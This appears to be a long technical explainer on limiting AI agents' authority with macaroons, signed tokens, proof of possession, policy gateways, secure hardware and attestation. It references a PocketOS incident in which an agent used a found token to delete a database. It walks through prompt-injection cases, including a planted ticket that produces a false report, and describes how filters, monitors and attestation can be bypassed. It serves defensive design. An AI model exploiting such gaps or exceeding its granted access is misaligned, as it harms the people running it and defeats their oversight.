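The methods in the table use three tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. Anyone with the key can check a MAC by recomputing it, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. A signature separates these abilities by using a private key to sign and a public key that can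 only check signatures.

### Deriving a macaroon

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a bearer token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. Suppose the reporting database accepts macaroons. It chooses a random root key *K*, which it keeps secret, and a public identifier that lets it find *K* again. It then computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).

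Each restriction gets a code of its own, with the previous code serving as the key:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "table = nightly_report")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "action = add rows")
*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 03:00 tonight")

The database adds the first two restrictions and gives the launcher the identifier, the text of both restrictions and *s*₂. Every night the launcher adds a deadline and gives the agent the identifier, the text of all three restrictions and *s*₃, but not the earlier codes.

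When the agent sends a request with this macaroon, the database looks up *K*, recomputes the whole chain from the text and compares the result with *s*₃. If they match, it checks each restriction against the request. It refuses the request if any restriction fails, including any it can't interpret.

Now suppose the agent hands part of the work to a helper and wants to limit it to 50 rows per request. It computes

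*s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, "rows ≤ 50")

and passes on *s*₄ in place of *s*₃. The agent already had everything this calculation needs, so it didn't have to ask the database or the launcher.

The helper can't remove either restriction. To remove the row limit, it would need *s*₃, and nobody knows how to compute that from *s*₄. If it deletes the deadline from the text instead, the database will compute HMAC(*s*₂, "rows ≤ 50"), which doesn't match *s*₄. To produce the matching code, the helper would need *s*₂, which only the database and the launcher have.

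The helper also can't extend its access by adding a looser restriction. If it adds "time < 09:00", the macaroon still stops working at 03:00, because every restriction has to hold. Adding a restriction can never make a macaroon allow more, so nobody has to work out whether the new permission is narrower than the old one, as they do with structured OAuth permissions.

The guarantee applies only to someone who never had the earlier code. If the launcher leaves *s*₂ in a file that the agent can read, the agent can use that macaroon, which has no deadline.

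*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines what it means to break a macaroon and analyses several ways of building one. Birgisson and colleagues report that this work produced complete security proofs for three constructions. It also showed that restrictions involving an outside party need encryption that detects tampering.

Speed was one of the original reasons for using HMAC. On the processor that Birgisson and colleagues used, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature took 458 microseconds to make and 27 to check. The difference matters much less for an agent, because a model takes far longer than 458 microseconds to write its next request.

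### Tokens that others can verify

Only a service that holds the root key can check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create an unrestricted one. This matters little for the reporting table, since someone who has taken over the database can alter the rows anyway. It matters more when services at several companies have to check the same token, or when an auditor wants to confirm who granted what.

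Public-key tokens avoid the problem. Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* describes a token made of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its root private key. Each signature covers the block's contents and a new public key, and the next block must be signed with the matching private key. The holder has the latest private key, so it can sign one more block, include another new public key, and pass the token on. Any service with the issuer's public key can then check the whole chain. In the project's example, a token granting four permissions takes 249 bytes, and adding one restriction brings it to 385.

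The signatures prevent anyone from removing or changing a block, but they don't prevent a holder from adding one containing "may also delete rows". Under the rules of Biscuit's policy language, the program that evaluates the token looks for basic rights only in the first block and ignores any added in later blocks. The guarantee that a holder can't widen the token's authority therefore depends partly on that program working correctly.

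UCAN, a specification for delegating authority between key holders, uses a separate signed document for each delegation. Each document specifies its issuer, its receiver, the command it permits, conditions on the command's arguments and an expiry time. For the running example, the chain of documents might look like this.

| Issuer | Receiver | Command | Condition | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
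| Database | Launcher | `/rows` | Table is `nightly_report` | 31 December |
| Launcher | Nightly agent | `/rows/add` | At most 500 rows | 03:00 |
| Nightly agent | Helper | `/rows/add` | At most 50 rows | 02:00 |

The helper signs its request and sends it with the chain. The database checks that the receiver named in each document issued the next one, that the chain leads back to the owner of the table, and that the request meets every condition. The earliest expiry applies, so the helper has until 02:00. Someone who copies the documents can't use them without the helper's private key.

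The three kinds of token differ mainly in who can check them and what a thief gains from a copy.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone with the secret root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the public keys in the chain |
| Can the checker forge one? | Yes | No | No |
| How a holder narrows it | Adds a restriction and a new code | Signs another block | Signs a document for a named receiver |
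| Does a copy work for a thief? | Yes, within its restrictions | Yes, within its restrictions | No |

None of these schemes ensures that a grant is narrow. In UCAN, the command `/` covers everything that can be done with a resource. UCAN's Powerline feature can also automatically give an agent all the authority that someone else receives in future, though the issuer can attach limits. PocketOS could have replaced its Railway token with a valid chain of signatures and still granted the power to delete every volume.

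Narrowing each grant also doesn't limit the total. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes signed tokens for a group of agents that plan a holiday. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives the flight agent a token for $1,500. Suppose it also gives $1,500 each to the agents for hotels, restaurants and local transport. Each token allows less than the user's $5,000, but together they allow $6,000. If an airline and a hotel each check the chain of tokens they receive, both will find their chain valid. To prevent the overspending, someone has to keep a running total across all four agents.

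### Making a copied token useless

Official guidance for OAuth recommends tying each token to a key, but doesn't require it. Zagidulin and Caballero report that most deployments still issue plain bearer tokens.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues set out the standard way to add this protection in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. Suppose a separate component holds a private key on the nightly agent's behalf. When the component asks for a token, it proves that it has the key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. The component then signs a new proof for every request to the database.

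| Part of the proof | Value | What the database can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Method (`htm`) | The type of request, here one that submits data | Use of the proof for another type of request |
| Address (`htu`) | Where the database accepts new rows | Use at another service |
| Time (`iat`) | 02:14:07 | An old proof |
| Identifier (`jti`) | A random value | A second use of the same proof |
| Token hash (`ath`) | The hash of the agent's token | Use with a different token |
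| Nonce (optional) | A value the database recently supplied | A proof made long in advance |

The database checks the signature and confirms that it came from the key tied to the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid signature.

A thief who intercepts both the token and a proof can try to reuse them at the same address. The database can prevent this by storing the identifier of each proof it accepts and rejecting repeats. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical when several servers share an address but don't share memory, so they also require each proof to expire quickly.

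Because a DPoP proof leaves out the request's contents, a compromised proxy that handles the request unencrypted could replace the rows without invalidating the proof. KYA-OS, a newer specification that Zagidulin and Caballero review, closes this gap for MCP calls by including a hash of the request's contents in each proof. Each proof also names the server it is for and lasts at most 60 seconds.

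Neither scheme helps much once hostile code can use the key to sign. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on an office computer and uses them at home, outside the bank's controls. The database can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable nonce. But code that can keep using the key can generate a new proof for each nonce, even if it can't copy the key. At PocketOS, proof of possession would have helped only if the agent couldn't access the key, since a key saved in the same file as the token would have been just as easy to find.

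### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines signed tokens, delegation and a gateway. A policy engine issues a short-lived token for each tool call the model proposes, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In the paper's sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must first obtain a token for reading the balance, and the recipient can't come only from untrusted text.

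The policy engine signs 13 claims, so nobody can alter them afterwards. Many of them are useful only when combined with information that changes after signing.

| Signed in the token | Live information also needed |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | Whether anyone has revoked the token |
| Agent and session | Which agent is presenting the token |
| Action, resource and declared purpose | What the actual request asks for |
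| Initial number of calls | How many calls remain |
| Issue and expiry times | The current time |
| Trust score at issue | The current score |
| Required earlier permissions and forbidden combinations | Which other tokens the agent holds in this session |
| Reference to the audit record | The record itself |

A signature alone can't enforce a limit on the number of calls. The token for sending money is the same string before and after its one permitted payment, so its signature is valid both times. The gateway needs a counter to detect that the agent has already used the token. If a company ran two gateways with separate counters, the agent could pay twice. Revocation also needs live information, as it does in every scheme that Zagidulin and Caballero reviewed.

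The check on combinations guards against small permissions adding up to a dangerous whole. For example, a policy can prevent an agent from holding a token for sensitive data and a token for sending messages outside the company in the same session. A service that examines only one token can't enforce this rule, however secure the token's signature. Suresh and Gao also provide a program that checks the policy in advance. In a customer-service example, it showed that nobody could obtain permission to delete a customer, because the policy required the holder to have another permission but prohibited holding both at once.

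An agent can delegate to another agent in the same session if the policy allows it. If the parent's token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's token must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

Suppose a parent may make 10 calls in the next 30 seconds and has a delegation depth of 2. It can give a child 4 calls, 20 seconds and a depth of 1, which lets the child delegate once more. The gateway checks every delegation back to the token that the policy engine signed.

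This rule is easier to check than most because the action and resource have to stay the same. It is also less flexible than a macaroon, because a parent that may edit the whole documentation folder can't limit a child to one page unless the policy engine issues a separate token for it. The depth limit applies only to formal delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that anyone who receives authority can use it on someone else's behalf, so a child at the maximum depth could still carry out requests from a fourth agent.

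The live trust score is the least convincing part of the design. By default, an agent starts at 0.8. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8, the minimum for sending money in the sample policy. After three anomalies in a row, AgentCap revokes all the agent's authority. An attacker could therefore stop an agent from working by planting text that provokes refusals.

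Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows percentages without and with AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User's tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 69.9 |
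| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 69.9 |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents completed 78.4% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent when there was no attack, and the two systems stopped about the same number of attacks. The comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand for each kind of task, while GPT-4o wrote Progent's as it went along.

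Three kinds of attack still worked with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and others used a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Suresh and Gao tested GPT-5.4 under the same policies, so these gaps remained, and its zeros are probably due to the model as well as to AgentCap. Each result also comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

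The benchmarks provide little evidence about the signatures, because Suresh and Gao assume that attackers can't forge a token or bypass the gateway. The results therefore depend on the policy checks, and a single trusted program with an unsigned list of permissions could have refused the same calls. The signatures matter when authority passes between separate components. In two smaller tests of this, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

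AgentCap returns the reason for each refused call, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative. Subramanian and Sengupta instead recommend that the component holding an agent's credentials make every refusal look the same, so that an attacker can't learn the rules by trial and error. Giving the reason is probably better for an unattended agent, provided that someone reviews repeated refusals in the morning.

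### Approvals that need several signatures

Requiring a second approval means that a thief who steals the developer's signing key can't use it alone to issue valid grants.

Macaroons can do this with a restriction that only another party can satisfy. For example, a macaroon could let the nightly agent correct old rows in the reporting table only if the head of the data team agrees.

1. The launcher chooses a random key and encrypts it twice, once for the data team's approval service and once with the macaroon's latest code, so that the database can recover it. It adds both encrypted copies to the macaroon as a restriction.
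2. The agent sends the first copy to the approval service, which decrypts it and finds the key and the condition it has to check.
3. If the head of the data team agrees, the service uses that key to create a second macaroon, which serves as the approval. It can add restrictions of its own, such as a five-minute deadline.
4. The agent ties the approval to the original macaroon and sends both to the database. The database recovers the key and checks the approval.

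Because of the link in the last step, a dishonest service that receives the approval can't use it with a different macaroon. The database doesn't need a connection to the approval service. To require two approvals, the launcher adds two such restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues also describe restrictions that require a message signed with a particular private key, so two of these with different keys would require two ordinary signatures.

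Requiring everyone's approval means that one lost key or one absent manager can block the work. A threshold scheme needs only some of the possible signers, such as any two of three. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two of the three is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The calculation fails if all three keys are on the developer's laptop, because one theft then takes them all. Threshold cryptography can make such a group produce one ordinary-looking signature, so the database needs no new software. NIST has a project on these methods and scheduled talks on them for September and October 2026.

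Two people can also sign the same mistake. Each has to see and sign the exact change, or the agent can alter it afterwards, as Commey found with an approved commit in ZTAC. When an agent runs unattended at night, the signers are asleep, so the company could let corrections wait until morning or use a program as the second signer. A simple program that compares the change with the write registry would be better than another language model, which might be fooled by the same planted ticket.

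### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash chain uses the same idea as a macaroon to protect a record of past actions. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

Suppose entry 2 records that the nightly agent added 500 rows, and somebody changes 500 to 5. The entry no longer matches *h*₂. If the person recalculates *h*₂, *h*₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Computing these hashes requires no secret key, so the person could recalculate every hash from *h*₂ onward. As with aiAuthZ's log, only a copy of the final hash kept elsewhere can then reveal the change.

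If the company copies the latest hash to a separate machine every hour, an administrator can still rewrite or delete up to an hour of the most recent entries undetected. A hash chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

AgentCap reduces the risk of missing entries by creating each decision and its record together. It puts the record's identifier in the token before signing, so an investigator who has the token can tell if its record is missing. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in October 2026, proposed a similar link, in which the program that allows an action also produces a cryptographic receipt for it. KYA-OS has the server sign its responses as well, with hashes of both the request and the response. Neither side can then plausibly deny its part in the exchange, which helps when two companies disagree about what an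 agent did.

A log like this would have settled some of the questions about PocketOS, but it would only have recorded the deletion, not prevented it.

### What the guarantees depend on

Every guarantee based on a signature or a MAC requires the key to stay secret. If a key is stolen, the damage depends on its position in the chain. Someone who steals the database's root key can make a macaroon with no restrictions, while someone who steals the helper's key in the UCAN example can add up to 50 rows per request to one table until 02:00.

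The program that checks the token also has to be correct. Some JWT software supports an algorithm called "none", which means the message has no signature. Fett and colleagues forbid servers from accepting it in a DPoP proof, because a server that did would accept proofs from anyone. Biscuit's rule about later blocks and AgentCap's counters also depend on ordinary code, which can have bugs.

Even a perfect check protects only the requests that go through it. If the database accepts macaroons but still accepts the developer's password, an agent that finds the password doesn't need a macaroon. Common databases don't accept macaroons, so the company would probably have to put a gateway in front of the reporting table. The gateway would check the macaroon and then log in to the database with an ordinary credential. Cryptography would protect the permission as far as the gateway, but beyond that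 the company would again depend on process-level enforcement.

Finally, these guarantees depend on the underlying cryptography being secure. A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that Biscuit and AgentCap use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking existing systems would take far fewer quantum resources than the lattice attack Anthropic published on 30 November. NIST (2026) assessed the lattice results and said on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but they see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

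### A valid signature on the wrong request

Suppose all these conditions hold for the nightly documentation agent. A customer claims in a ticket that yesterday's 40 failed payments were a test and that the nightly report should show none. The agent accepts the claim and prepares a row that records zero failed payments.

The component that holds the agent's key signs a fresh proof. The database recomputes the macaroon's codes and finds that they match. The request adds a row to `nightly_report` before 03:00, and nobody has used the proof before. The row is well within the registry's limits. The log correctly records that the agent, acting for the developer, added the row at 02:14, and no one alters that entry later.

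The payments failed, so the report is wrong. AgentCap could refuse the row if its policy required the figure to come from a trusted source. But the agent's job is to report what customers write in their tickets, so the same rule would also refuse the legitimate rows.

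## What does secure hardware add?

The signing key on the developer's laptop is an ordinary file, so hostile code can copy it. Secure hardware can hold the key in a chip instead. Some hardware can also isolate a program from the machine that hosts it and prove to others which program is running.

### Keys that a chip uses but does not release

A program sends data to a secure chip, which returns a signature. The private key never enters the computer's main memory, so software can't copy it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) does this in most business PCs, and Apple's Secure Enclave does it in iPhones and Macs. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that holds keys for many programs. A company can keep one in its data centre or rent one from a cloud provider.

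An attacker who briefly controls a laptop can copy a key file and go on signing from anywhere until somebody revokes the key. If the key is in a TPM instead, the attacker can sign with it while they control the laptop but can't copy it. Many chips can also sign a statement that they created a key and will not release it, so a service can require such keys.

Secure hardware does not check whether the requests it signs are appropriate. A hardware security module (HSM) that signs for any program with the right password gives little protection if that password is in a file the agent can read.

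### Isolating a running program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program and its data. The processor isolates the program's memory, and usually encrypts it, so that even the host's operating system can't read it. Intel's older SGX protects a small part of a program, called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, and Nvidia offers similar protection for its graphics processors (GPUs), which run the models. Vendors sell all of this as confidential computing.

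If the company's gateway ran in a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who took over the cloud provider's host could not read the database password or rewrite the policy, but could still switch the machine off. The isolation would not help against someone who broke into the gateway through a bug in its own code, because they would already be inside the protected area.

### Remote attestation

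The company also needs to tell a protected gateway from an ordinary program that imitates it, and remote attestation provides the evidence. For example, if the company keeps the database password on a key server, the server should release it only to the approved gateway.

1. The key server sends the gateway a random number, the nonce, that it has never used before.
2. The processor has already computed a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the software it loaded when the virtual machine started.
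3. The gateway creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a report that covers *m*, the nonce and the new public key *pk*.
4. The processor signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer:

   report = Sign(*m*, H(nonce, *pk*))

5. The key server appraises the report. It checks the signature, compares *m* with the value for the approved gateway, and recomputes the hash to confirm that the nonce is the one it just sent.
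6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the password with *pk*. Only the gateway has the private key that decrypts it.

Changing one line of the gateway's code changes *m*, and replaying last week's report fails because of the nonce. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested similar checks in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* by altering the measured code, the report or the response the report covered, and the checks caught all 210 alterations.

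The measurement *m* is only a hash, so the company has to know which source code produces it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends code that anyone can audit and rebuild to get the same measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the list of approved measurements also has to be current. Otherwise, the key server might give the password to an old version of the gateway with a known flaw.

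A genuine attestation report can still come from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine while the client checked a legitimate one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

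### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, adapts passkeys to agents. A passkey is a key pair that a person's phone, computer or security key holds for one website. The person unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN to sign a login, and the browser determines which site the signature is for, so a fake site can't use the signature to log in to the real one. An unattended agent can't use passkeys because a person must approve each login.

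In this design, a separate program called the authenticator sits between the agent and the secure hardware. It runs outside the agent's account and keeps a different key for each service. The harness reads the destination from the live network connection and passes it to the authenticator, so the model can request an action but can't choose which service the signature is for.

A person sets the limits in a mandate and signs it with their own passkey. The mandate for the nightly agent's work on the reporting table might look like this.

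| Part of the mandate | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's key | The hash of its public key for the database gateway |
| Minimum protection | A key held in a chip |
| Service | The database gateway |
| Permitted action | Add rows to `nightly_report` |
| Action that needs fresh approval | Correct an existing row |
| Delegation to other agents | Not allowed |
| Expiry | 31 December |

When the agent wants to add a row at 02:14, the request goes through these steps:

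1. The gateway sends a fresh challenge. The harness gives it to the authenticator, along with the gateway's address.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and permits the action.
3. It signs the address, the challenge, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter that rises with every signature.
4. The gateway checks the signature and each signed value. If the counter has not risen, somebody may have cloned the key, so the gateway revokes it.
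5. The gateway issues a short-lived token that works only with proof of possession of the agent's key.

Before any correction to an old row, the authenticator sends a summary of the exact change to the developer's phone. The correction waits until the developer approves it, even if they are asleep. Their passkey signs only that correction, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action.

Chip makers describe their protections in different formats, so Ganesan sorts these protections into four assurance levels (ALs). For example, a service could require AL2 and a person's approval to publish software, without having to understand every kind of chip. The last column of the table below is based on the definitions of these levels, not on tests.

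| Level | Where the key is | What an attacker who controls the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Copy the key |
| AL1 | In the system's key store without separate hardware, or the service relies on a cloud identity alone | Probably copy or impersonate it |
| AL2 | In a chip such as a TPM | Use the key while in control, but not copy it |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent and measures the harness | Switch the agent off, but not read or use the key unless the TEE fails |

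The nightly agent could reach AL2 on the developer's laptop. To reach AL3, it would have to move to a confidential virtual machine, receive its keys only after a successful attestation, and keep them for a single task.

The Agent Authenticator is a design with an informal security analysis, and its main properties have not yet been formally proved. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of its speed, cost or ease of use.

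Ganesan expects the design would have blocked three of the paper's five incidents and contained the other two, but secure hardware provides only part of that protection. The design would contain the GitHub leak because the mandate names the permitted repositories, and an ordinary scoped token can also restrict access that way. The chip matters more in the Nx attack, where malicious software collected keys from developers' disks, though developers would still have to remove every other usable key from those disks. Many services don't accept the chip's signatures, so the authenticator would have to get ordinary tokens for them and keep those tokens away from the model. Ganesan rates actions with such tokens at AL1 or lower.

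Replacing the developer's old signing key with a passkey stops a thief who copies the laptop's files from issuing new grants, provided the passkey can't leave its device, as Ganesan recommends. But an ordinary passkey prompt doesn't display the text of a mandate, so the developer relies on other software to show what the signature covers. A compromised laptop could show a narrow mandate while requesting a signature for a broad one. Displaying the mandate on the developer's phone would make this attack harder.

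The authenticator also controls logins, not network traffic. A planted ticket can't make the agent log in to an attacker's server with the company's credentials, but it might lead the agent to send customer data to a server that needs no login. Preventing that would require a network restriction.

### Agents and gateways in protected hardware

Several research groups have built systems that run agents, or the gateways they use, inside TEEs.

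Jin and colleagues put an OpenClaw agent and its safety filter in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so that users could verify that the filter had checked each reply. The model ran outside the enclaves. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) instead placed many agents in one confidential virtual machine, with the model on a protected GPU. A component outside the agent's process checks each tool call against the user's policy.

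*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones and similar devices that gives the agent, the model and other applications each their own confidential virtual machine, because their makers may not trust one another. Xie and colleagues protected a gateway between agents and model providers. Such a gateway normally handles every prompt in readable form and could change a command in the model's reply before the agent runs it.

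| What ran in protected hardware | Hardware | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| An agent and its safety filter | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 25–38%, plus about 0.1 s per attestation |
| Many agents and a model | AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 | 7% over ordinary virtual machines, 36% over containers |
| Agent, model and applications, kept separate | Prototype of Arm's TEE | Less than 5.15% |
| A gateway to model providers | A cloud enclave | 5.7 ms for a small request, 183 ms for 4 MB |

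These figures come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Bodea and colleagues' prototype lacked the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the policy checks. They estimated from a separate measurement that the barrier would add at most 0.03%. Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype board because nobody yet sold hardware with Arm's new TEE. The chatbot took more than 90 seconds to answer on that board even without protection, so the percentage may be different on a faster device.

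Attestation can take longer than a request. Bodea and colleagues needed 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, though a system can reuse many of these results. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.18 seconds for attestation on a different setup, an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H200.

None of these delays would matter to a job that runs overnight. Jin and colleagues' protected machine cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one at $0.0104, so an hour a night would cost the company about 19 cents instead of 1. The engineering work would probably cost far more.

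The company would get more from protecting its gateway with secure hardware than from protecting the agent. Xie and colleagues kept the code that handles readable text to 851 lines, and left billing and account management outside the enclave so that changes to them would not alter the measurement. They planted ten flaws in the code to test whether coding agents could audit it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. An agent that installs packages and writes its own scripts is much harder to audit, and its launch measurement covers less of what it will run.

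Some companies, including Apple with Private Cloud Compute and Meta with Private Processing, already run AI services on attested hardware, mainly to keep users' data private from the operator. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists what agents need beyond a protected call to a model, such as isolated tool calls, confidential long-term memory, proof of origin for messages between agents, and current attestation evidence.

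### Who may ask for a signature?

Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it launched and their descendants, and also checks their code signatures where the system supports this. Both checks run in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the ancestry check.

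A more ordinary risk is that the nightly agent installs a malicious package. The package's code then runs as a descendant of the agent and passes the ancestry check, so the mandate provides most of the protection. The hostile code can get signatures for adding rows to the reporting table, but not for deleting the table, and it can't take the key to another machine.

Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines, each with its own attestation, as a stronger barrier. These could keep other software on the laptop from posing as the agent, but they wouldn't separate the agent from a package it installed inside the same virtual machine.

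### The same measurement on a good night and a bad one

Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A launch measurement identifies the software that started. The nightly agent reads its tickets after launch, so its measurement is the same whether or not a ticket contains a planted instruction.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. Their content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in one test, and the replies it missed would still come with a valid report. The developer also loads the agent after the measurement, to keep its design private. If the agent could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues recommend letting the developer add only text that can't run as a program.

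*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for shared scientific computers that monitors what an agent does, because an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction still has valid credentials. Software on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central program, which compares it with limits on files, addresses, tools and amounts of data. The system can then slow, suspend or stop the agent.

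The method detected all four kinds of attack in the test, typically in under a second. The limits alone caught 75%, and adding a list of known attack patterns raised this to 100%. Li and colleagues call the method "behavioral attestation", but its evidence comes from software rather than a chip, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could falsify it. Detection within a second would also have been too late at PocketOS, where one request deleted the database.

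### Trust in chip makers and cloud providers

Attestation lets the company trust less of the software on a machine, but the company still has to trust whoever makes the hardware and signs the reports. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon runs the host, isolates the enclave and signs the measurement. Jin and colleagues accept this because it doesn't require a developer to trust another organization. The same reasoning applies to a company that already keeps its database at Amazon. A company that wants protection from Amazon needs a different root of trust.

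The company also depends on the manufacturer's plans. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. A gateway written for an SGX enclave would eventually need a new design, new approved measurements and another audit.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that place a device between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM broke SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer servers with DDR5 memory and affected Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000 to build, and the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

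Intel and AMD both responded that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM, though it pointed to a memory-integrity mode on newer processors that gives some extra protection against Battering RAM. It kept the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

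Manufacturers of secure enclaves had already stated that they don't protect against physical attacks, and customers could have learned this from the technical papers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His objection seems right for the main use of confidential computing, which is to keep data from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers.

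More attacks followed in 2026, and several needed no physical access.

| Attack | Disclosed | Affected technology | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Runs code inside a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes protected memory, forges attestation |
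| DDRop | September | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Breaks memory protection, forges attestation on TDX |
| Mior | November | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software, including its BIOS | Reads and changes protected memory, forges attestation |
| Skyfall | November | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Reads data from a protected virtual machine |

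Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked worked every time in the researchers' tests. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list $159 worth of parts for their device and say it can be installed within minutes. They suggest that a rogue technician or someone who handles the server during delivery could do this. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode would protect other customers' virtual machines from some of the tampering, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

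AMD has responded differently to flaws that software can exploit than to physical attacks. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD lists firmware for Mior and processor updates for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to send server makers the wider platform updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A company that rents its servers has to wait for the cloud provider to install the updates. For side channels, which reveal data through traces such as patterns of memory access, AMD leaves more of the protection to developers. AMD's *TDXRay*, a reply to research on Intel's technology, describes the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against, and recommends writing code whose timing does not depend on secret data.

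These attacks are of little use to a customer who plants instructions in a ticket, or to an attacker who gets a malicious package onto the developer's laptop, because neither controls the cloud host or the building it is in. The attacks matter if the company wants to protect the gateway from the cloud provider, or has to rely on a report from a machine that somebody else owns.

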